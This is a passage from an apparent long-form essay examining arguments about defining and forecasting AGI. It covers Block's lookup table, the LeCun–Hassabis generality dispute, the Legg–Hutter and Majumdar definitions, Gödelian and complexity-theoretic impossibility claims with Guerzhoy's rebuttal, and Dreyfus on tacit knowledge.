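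Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation is 160 words long and there are only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Proudfoot includes "in the actual world" in Turing's criterion to exclude such cases, and notes that Block agreed his machine was only a logical possibility. Turing and Newman had discussed a similar problem in 1952. A program that worked through every possible game of chess would play perfectly, but their Manchester computer would have needed billions of years to run it.

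The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table is irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right answers, we have to ask how any given system produces them. He compares the problem to judging whether an apple grew on a tree. A quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from another person's conversation because we know they have a brain like ours, but we can't assume that about a computer.

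Maudlin's point weakens the case that AGI has already arrived, at least for anyone who thinks AGI must involve real intelligence. But it doesn't support the argument that AGI will never arrive. If a machine can seem intelligent without being so, then perception doesn't determine what is intelligent, and the opening premise is false. Block's machine could also do a great deal of intellectual work without having any intelligence.

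### Never agreed is not never capable

A system's effect on jobs or science depends on what it can do, whether or not people call it intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov regardless of whether chess requires thought. If a program reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist and costs less, a hospital can save the radiologist's salary even if no doctor there considers the program intelligent. A correct proof found by a machine is still correct if mathematicians refuse to credit the machine.

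A few jobs are exceptions. Someone who visits a therapist or confides in a priest may want to be understood by another mind, and would get less from the conversation if they believed the listener didn't have one. In such jobs, how well a machine works depends partly on how people perceive it. AI Impacts' survey questions mostly leave these cases out.

The argument is therefore a decent reason to expect people to disagree for a long time about whether AGI has arrived, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will lack any particular ability. Its effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster decides that AGI has arrived. It hardly affects a forecast of when machines will be able to do every job more cheaply than people. It affects the Forecasting Research Institute's date more, because that date depends on its panel's agreement.

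Calling a system AGI can also have financial consequences. Under an October 2025 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI. If OpenAI announces that it has, a panel of experts must verify the claim, according to Scientific American. Those experts would face all the disagreements above, and two equally qualified panels could disagree about the same machine.

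## Is general intelligence just the range of things humans can do?

Perception might limit AGI in a second way. People can recognise and test only abilities within human experience, so "general" intelligence may mean intelligence that has the same range as ours. A machine that works differently from a brain will probably have a different range. On this argument, it may never count as general, whatever else it can do.

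Most definitions of AGI describe the range of tasks humans can do. A machine only has to cover that range, and it may also do things no person can. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human abilities to a landscape and computers to a flood rising over it. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and movement and social skill are on the peaks. In 1998, Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048.

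### Are humans general?

Yampolskiy thinks humans are not general intelligences. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans don't meet this definition because programs already do things that no unaided person could learn, such as telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, or recovering a password from the sound of typing.

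He also cites a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them in a random order, so that the brain received every image with its pixels scrambled in the same way. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has tried this, but a simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn as well from scrambled pictures as from ordinary ones. However, it usually needs more examples of ordinary pictures than a network designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related.

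The "no free lunch" theorem makes this trade-off precise. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so if every sequence is equally likely, no method of guessing does better than tossing a coin. A method can do better only if some patterns are more common than others and it favours those patterns. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI combining many algorithms would escape the theorem, but a program that chooses between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

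The AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in 2019 that our universe does favour some patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out an intelligence that could handle every task we might practically meet. He called that "universality", and reserved "generality" for the narrower ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks across the whole of human experience. In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet admits that this ability is general only in a limited sense. People can't really think in four dimensions, for example. They are reasonably good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

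Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but that definition is much stricter than any the forecasters in earlier sections had in mind. He accepts that it makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence. Someone who adopted it would have to forecast a later date for "AGI", but would have no reason to change their forecast for machines that can do human jobs.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

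LeCun made the same point more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called our apparent generality an illusion and gave chess as an example. He said humans are bad at chess because we don't have the memory to search through enough moves.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation) and said that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

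LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention let them solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

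Neither man's standard for generality separates the cases we care about. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any of today's AI models, so it would count as general under Hassabis's theoretical standard. Under LeCun's, nothing finite could be general. The practical question is how many tasks a system can learn with a realistic amount of time and data, and the two men disagree about that less than their argument suggests. A month later at Davos, both said that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

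LeCun also uses the term "human-level intelligence", as Yampolskiy's quotations show. His claim that general intelligence doesn't exist is therefore an objection to the name, and it doesn't support the view that AGI will never be achieved. LeCun himself has estimated that AI able to replicate a human worker is about ten years away.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The researchers would measure it by how fast it learns. They criticise definitions that require a system to perform tasks straight away, because testers would need an endless list of benchmarks. But testers would still have to choose which tasks to measure learning speed on, and the proposal leaves open what makes a task useful.

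### A measure of intelligence without humans in it

The best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to people is by Shane Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a verbal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

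- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities of its responses.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can never exceed 1.
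- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit halves it.

In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The full measure adds up performance in this environment and infinitely many others, and an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

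Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The measure is also difficult to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a computer can approach its true value but never calculate it exactly.

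A deeper problem with the word "shortest" is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose environment A takes 10 bits to describe in one language and environment B takes 20, while in another language the lengths are swapped. The table shows how this changes the comparison between a machine that is good at A and a person who is good at B, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

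| | Score in A | Score in B | Overall, first language | Overall, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. Changing the language alters the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and each bit doubles or halves a program's weight. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a result that the right choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal. Choosing a language that seems natural would bring the human point of view back in, because it would have to seem natural to somebody. Legg himself relies on human tasks when he forecasts "minimal AGI".

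### AGI as a relation

If no measure is neutral, the definition can state what it depends on. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, much as "this town is to the north" is incomplete until we know where the speaker is standing. The complete version is

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

which means that system A is AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a set of weights μ, a scoring rule Π and a budget B of computing, memory, data, time and tools. (Here μ stands for the weights on tasks, not for an environment.) The system must meet nine conditions. The first is breadth: on a task drawn at random according to the weights, it must reach a required score with at least a required probability. Others concern learning new tasks quickly, combining skills and knowing how confident to be.

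To see why the weights matter, suppose we score a machine and a person on text tasks and physical tasks, then average the results.

| | Text tasks | Physical tasks | Average, weighted 80/20 | Average, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Person | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The machine is ahead whenever text tasks carry more than about 71% of the weight. An insurance office might reasonably give text tasks that much weight, while a hospital ward might reasonably give them less.

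The weights matter only because each of the two is better at something. If the machine's physical score rose above 0.90, it would be ahead under any weighting. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest possible average, across all weightings, is its score on its worst task. So a definition that requires success at "every task", as HLMI does, needs no weights, but someone still has to decide what counts as a task.

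Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this because it requires a change larger than the share of failures the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. Moving five percentage points of weight onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to 7% at most, so it still qualifies as AGI.

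### Does "cannot be certified" mean "cannot exist"?

Majumdar argues that no program, including an AI examining itself, can correctly sort all possible AI systems into those that are AGI and those that aren't. The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour.

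The proof assumes that at least one possible system is AGI, so it doesn't show that AGI can't exist. If no possible system were AGI, a program that always answered "no" would be a perfect certifier.

The theorem also does not rule out good evidence about a particular system. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random according to the agreed weights and the system succeeds at all of them. They can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks, because a system with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 tasks without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Employers also hire people on evidence that falls short of certainty. Similarly, an AI could improve itself by keeping the changes that raise its test scores, without proving that it is AGI.

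Rice's theorem probably does not apply here. It covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition gives each system a limited budget. If the budget limits running time and the list of tasks is finite, any system could in principle be run on every task until its time was up and the results checked, though this might take far too many resources.

### Who chooses the tasks?

One option is to borrow the tasks from psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, as Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors did in a 2025 definition. Goldfeder and colleagues quote it as requiring AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject it as inconsistent because it calls the human range general, but this objection is again mostly about the word "general".

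Chollet's criticism of psychometrics is more useful. Intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, and psychologists validate the tests by checking whether they predict things people value, such as success at school. Someone who does well on one kind of test tends to do well on others, so psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, so it could match an educated adult on every test and still fail at jobs that any such adult could do.

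Gary Marcus is one of the 33 signatories, but he also shares the standard Hassabis set at Davos, which hardly any well-educated adult could meet. Even a careful critic can therefore use two standards, and a machine might meet one many years before the other.

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, writing in The Hinternet (2025), thinks any such choice is arbitrary. He starts from the definition of AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In March 2025 ChatGPT could help him with Russian but not with Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, mostly in Uzbekistan. He expected AI to manage Karakalpak by 2027. But some village may speak a dialect that only doubtfully counts as Karakalpak, and families and couples have private words, such as one pair of twins' use of "bows" for cows. He argues that speaking any of these is as much a human task as speaking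 Russian. In his view, anyone who declares that AGI has arrived has decided which human activities don't count, and he regards that decision as political.

He is right that there is no natural place to stop, but a vague boundary doesn't make every judgement arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, yet a lorry-load is clearly a heap and three grains are not. For most purposes, a system that could do every paid job but didn't know the twins' word for a cow would clearly count as generally intelligent. No human knows all these private languages either, so his version of the definition compares one machine with the whole of humanity.

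After readers objected to the essay, Smith-Ruiu revised the claim he was arguing against in a second piece for The Hinternet. He now thinks defenders of AGI should say that it can in principle *learn* any intellectual task that a human could do. It need not know Karakalpak in advance, as long as it can work out the grammar and learn to converse as a human linguist might. He concedes that this answers the objection about languages. He also admits that he left out the word "intellectual" in his first argument when he brought in the twins, whose game is about affection rather than information. But he stands by the wider point that people do much more than solve problems.

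The revision makes his standard easier to test, as long as "in principle" doesn't mean unlimited time. Testers could give a machine and a linguist the same recordings of an unfamiliar dialect and the same month to learn it. A weaker form of his political point still holds. A definition based on "economically valuable work", like OpenAI's, gives little or no weight to raising one's own children or comforting a friend, so a machine could meet it without being good at either.

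### What this means for dates

Majumdar calls AGI timelines a "category error" because there is no single event for them to predict. This is a fair criticism of a bare prediction such as "AGI 2027". It hardly applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which specifies the occupations, the share of tasks, the level of performance and the maximum cost, so a predicted date for that milestone is meaningful even if it turns out to be wrong.

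Forecasters who agree on everything a machine will be able to do can still give dates many years apart if they disagree about which tasks count and by how much. Suppose the machine in the earlier example keeps its 0.95 on text tasks and gains 0.05 a year on physical ones, while the person's scores stay the same. With an 80/20 weighting, the machine is ahead today. With a 50/50 weighting, it needs 0.65 on physical tasks to draw level, which takes seven years. If it has to equal the person at both kinds of task, it needs 0.90 on physical tasks, which takes twelve years.

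Requiring a machine to learn, rather than just perform, could move the date again. Most of the definitions behind published forecasts are based on what a system can do. According to The Decoder, LeCun said in May 2026 that today's language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. By his standard, a model that had picked up every office skill from its training data might not qualify, while a model with few skills that learned new ones very quickly might qualify before it could do anyone's job.

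As long as the machine keeps improving at everything on the list, none of these choices can stop it from eventually qualifying. If its physical score stopped rising at 0.60, its average under the 50/50 weighting would stay at 0.775, just short of the person's 0.80, and it would never qualify, but only because it had stopped getting better at physical work.

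## Has anyone proved that AGI cannot be built?

Nobody has, although people often present two arguments as proofs. The older one uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that no machine can match a human mathematician. The newer one, from 2024, uses computational complexity theory to conclude that learning from human data can't produce a humanlike AI with any realistic amount of computing. Both start from real theorems, but problems arise in applying those theorems to actual people and machines.

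### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so precisely that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic fails to prove some true statements about numbers.

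He did this by giving every formula a number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about formulas. For a system F, he could then construct a statement G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in F". If F proved G, it could also prove by arithmetic that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, which is what G means, so G is true.

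The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He reasoned that every machine is a physical version of some formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that the machine can't prove but that we can see to be true. Adding the statement to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable statement. Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. If he is right, nobody could even in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

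The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose mathematicians all rely on a single procedure and know that it never leads to a false result. They could write down the Gödel statement for that procedure and know it to be true, although the procedure can't establish it. Penrose concluded that they can't be using any procedure they could know to be reliable. He thought the best explanation was that brains use some physical process, probably a quantum one, that no computer can reproduce.

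### What the mathematician would have to know

We can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. To outdo the machine, a mathematician must also know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, and it is far from clear that people can do any better.

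Nearly all mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic will never lead to a contradiction. But a machine that matched a whole human mind might run on a program with billions of parts, and nobody could tell by looking at the program whether it was consistent. People have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a handful of axioms that Gottlob Frege had taken for basic logic.

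Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, concluded in 1967 that the argument still allows a person to be a machine, but not one that knows both its own program and that the program is consistent. Gödel was similarly cautious, concluding that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't claim to have proved it. Neither conclusion would stop an engineer from building a machine as capable as a mathematician. At most, nobody could prove that its reasoning was free of contradictions.

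Turing had already given another reply to the argument from Gödel's theorem in a 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorem limits consistent systems, and the assertions of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes don't form one. Today's language models make mathematical mistakes, as mathematicians do. A machine can make them even if its electronics follow exact rules, just as a calculator with working circuits can run a program that gets tax wrong.

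Lucas replied that people don't reason like an inconsistent formal system. If a formal system contains a contradiction, ordinary logic lets it prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. When people notice a contradiction, they go back and correct something, so Lucas regarded our inconsistencies as slips and not as part of how we think. This is true of people, but a program could also keep a list of its beliefs, look for conflicts and withdraw whichever belief has the least support. Lucas would need to show that no program can correct itself as well as we do, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help him do that.

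C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compares Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley applies the same method to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a mental power he lacks.

Even some philosophers who agree with Lucas that minds aren't machines think his proof fails. David Coder argues in *Goedel's Theorem and Mechanism* that the theorem could show at most that not all minds are machines. Most people have never followed a proof of the theorem, so they have never outdone a machine in the way Lucas describes.

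Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on the forecasts. In a later retrospective, also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas says he wrote the original paper to show that minds are not Turing machines, which is a claim about what minds are. None of the definitions behind the published dates requires a machine to establish its own Gödel statement, and neither does any job. A system could fail at that task and still write software, treat patients and discover new theorems.

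### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

In 2024, a team led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, made an argument aimed at present-day AI. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could reproduce it in principle, but they deny that anybody could find the right program in practice by learning from data.

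In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to use these examples to produce a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves in a roughly humanlike way in new situations.

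"Roughly" sets a very low bar. For each situation s there is a set B_s of behaviours that a person might show, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia's program A succeeds if

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where |B_s| ÷ |B| is the score from guessing at random and n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as n grows. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are humanlike in each situation, guessing scores 1%, and a program that scored 1.1% might pass. Her method doesn't even have to produce such a program every time, only with a probability that also doesn't shrink too fast.

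The team claims that this problem, which they call "AI-by-Learning", is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. For an intractable problem, every method eventually needs far more steps than that as n grows. The table compares how long n² and 2ⁿ steps would take on a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

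| Size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | About a million | A trillionth of a second |
| 60 | 3,600 | About 10¹⁸ | About a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 10³⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 150 | 22,500 | About 10⁴⁵ | Over three billion times the age of the universe |

Faster computers hardly help with growth like this. A computer a thousand times faster could handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time.

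### From the puzzle to the conclusion

To show that a new problem is hard, computer scientists often use a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also solve one they already believe to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called "Perfect-vs-Chance", whose difficulty follows from a theorem in Hirahara's 2022 paper, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

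In the puzzle, the solver receives a stream of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s labeled 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Determining which is true is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning. She could use it on the puzzle as follows:

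1. She treats the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and runs her method on them.
2. She tests the resulting program on fresh examples. If it gets 55% of 10,000 labels right, luck is an absurdly unlikely explanation.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. If none does, she answers that it doesn't.

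All of this would be fast, so she could quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution. The team concludes that her method can't exist and calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The proof depends on an unproven assumption, a version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Roughly, the conjecture is that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe it, so relying on it is a small weakness.

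Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind one ability at a time, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and fit them together, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

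### Guerzhoy's objection

In November 2024 Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He identifies a flaw in the first step above, where Dr Ingenia applies her method to the puzzle. She designed it to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples need not have anything to do with people. Her method could work very well on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

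The proof works only if her method has to succeed on every possible source of examples that a computer can generate quickly, which the paper's appendix does require. But that makes it a theorem about a universal learner, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, on standard assumptions, some simple rules are practically impossible to learn from examples. Encryption depends on this. A good cipher is easy to run, but an eavesdropper can't learn to predict its output from samples.

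Human behaviour has much more structure than that. A person playing chess almost always makes legal moves, and a person writing English rarely produces a random string of letters. Photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learner can exploit this structure, which the proof does not take into account.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to another task. Every step still holds if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs have learned to classify. The proof would therefore also show that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which takes a few lines of code.

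In February 2024 the Dutch-studies site Neerlandistiek reported on a talk in which van Rooij's team described the result more cautiously, saying the learning problem was hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification makes the theorem much easier to accept, but designing an AI system consists largely of making such assumptions, known as inductive biases. One example is the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Nobody knows whether suitable inductive biases exist for AGI, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

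Guerzhoy says van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only examples a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy replies that these examples still include ciphers and all sorts of strings that no human would produce. A proof that human behaviour is nearly that varied might be possible, and he says it would be very interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

He also considers a possible repair. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour may be as unpredictable as a cipher. If someone encrypts messages with a secret key, no observer could learn to predict the output. But the person's colleagues and employer couldn't predict it either, and nobody would call a machine unintelligent because it couldn't. If the examples included the person's intermediate steps, the task might become easy. A successful repair would have to find behaviour that is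 unlearnable and that an intelligent machine would need to learn.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to cite the theorem as an established result, so the dispute isn't over. Guerzhoy seems clearly right that the proof doesn't establish its headline claim. He doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij's team that nobody has proved it inevitable.

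### Hard in general, manageable in practice

Parcel delivery shows why a hardness theorem may not matter much in a particular case. Finding the shortest route through a set of stops is a classic hard problem. A driver with 120 parcels could visit the addresses in more than 10¹⁹⁸ different orders, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route for every map. Yet delivery firms plan good routes every morning. Real addresses lie along streets and cluster in towns, so software can discard nearly all the orders without checking them.

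A van driver can also accept a route that is 2% too long, whereas the Ingenia Theorem is meant to rule out even very rough success. But a problem's structure sometimes makes exact solutions possible too. In 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Guerzhoy gives an example from logic. Suppose a host has a list of conditions such as "either Ann comes or Bob stays at home" and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies all of them. A computer can answer quickly, even for thousands of guests, if each condition mentions at most two people, but the problem is hard in general if conditions may mention three.

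A hardness theorem also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, but human learning happens at one particular scale. To rule out AGI by some date, a theorem would have to state how much computation learning takes at that scale, and the Ingenia Theorem does not. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing from the same limitation that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or of people. This is too sweeping, since we rely on such results whenever we trust encryption.

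Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard. A language model that picked each next word at random from a list of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 times, and real models match human text far more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that current systems look humanlike only in undemanding tests, and that rigorous ones expose large differences. Their reply has some support, since the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a human mostly made small talk. But a system that does worse than a person in a hard test can still do much better than chance.

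More recent theory by Hirahara, whose theorem van Rooij's team used, and Mikito Nanashima is more relevant. They studied which sources of data an efficient program can learn to predict, and characterise them by how well a program can compress the data as it arrives. Human writing is quite compressible, which is encouraging for machine learning but doesn't settle how much of human thought can be learned from text.

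### What a valid proof would need

A proof that AGI is impossible needs a precise definition of AGI, which shouldn't require a machine to imitate people. Van Rooij's team writes of "human-like or human-level" systems as if the two went together. But in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and soon played far better than any person, though its moves weren't always humanlike. A theorem about copying human behaviour wouldn't apply to this kind of learning. The proof would also have to be about building AGI, whereas Majumdar's argument that no program can certify every possible AGI is about recognising it.

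The proof would then have to show that the tasks in the definition are inherently hard, even with the structure they have in our world and at the scale people deal with. It would have to cover every way of building a machine, including methods that start with extensive built-in knowledge and methods that copy the brain. A proof limited to learning from examples would support only the weaker claim that present methods can't produce AGI.

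The hardest requirement for such a proof is to show why it doesn't also rule out human brains. Brains are physical objects that do everything AGI is supposed to do. If thought is computation, as van Rooij's team accepts, then a child is a learning system that starts with some innate structure and acquires humanlike behaviour within about twenty years. The genome that guides brain development holds less than a gigabyte of information. Children would be counterexamples to any claimed proof that no learning system could do this.

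A defender can answer that evolution found the innate structure and had billions of years to search for it. This is a reasonable point about the cost of repeating that search, which by Cotra's highest biological anchor would take vastly more computation than any company can afford. But engineers don't have to repeat it. They can study its results and try designs that evolution never reached.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, supposes that producing a human-level mind by any physical process is intractable. Since the Earth produced one, either P = NP, so that problems of this kind are tractable after all, or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. The second option is possible even if such events are very rare, because only the planets where they happen have observers. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely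 event. An even simpler explanation is that producing a mind was never one of the intractable cases.

To avoid all this, a proof would have to identify something that brains do and computers can't. Penrose proposes that the brain relies on an uncomputable physical process, though nobody has found one there. Even if he were right about the physics, his argument would apply only to computers, and engineers who discovered how neurons exploit the process could try to build a device that exploits it too. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith instead argue that the brain is a complex system that no mathematics can adequately model.

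## Does intelligence depend on a body and a world that cannot be modelled?

Some critics of AI argue that people become intelligent by seeing, touching and handling things in a world they share with others, which a computer doesn't do. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) add a mathematical claim that people and their surroundings are too complex for anyone to model, and that nobody can therefore program or train a machine to behave as we do. Both arguments identify real weaknesses in AI systems, but neither shows that the weaknesses are permanent.

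### Skills that people can't put into words

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the older argument. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was then a centre of AI work, hired him as a consultant, and he wrote a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and didn't want to publish it, but it became the institute's most requested report (Fjelland, 2020, *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*). Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

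He argued that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't state it. A common example, from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left and regains balance. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed it should be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

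Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people begin by following explicit rules and mostly stop doing so as they become experts. When experts try to explain what they do, they usually fall back to a lower level of skill, so a program built from the rules they state would miss an important part of their expertise. Dreyfus also thought that understanding comes from having a body and growing up in a culture. We know what a chair is partly because we have sat on chairs. Computers have no body, childhood or culture, so in his view they couldn't become intelligent at all.

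Ragnar Fjelland, of the University of Bergen, sums this up by saying that computers are "not in the world". He also argues that they can only find correlations in data and can't learn what causes what, because they can't intervene. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, but doesn't cause it, and the surest way to find that out is to push the needle down and see whether it rains.

One of his examples is a Google model that estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. In 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was twice the US health authorities' figure. It had probably relied partly on searches that people make every winter, however much flu there is.

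### Robots and learning without rules

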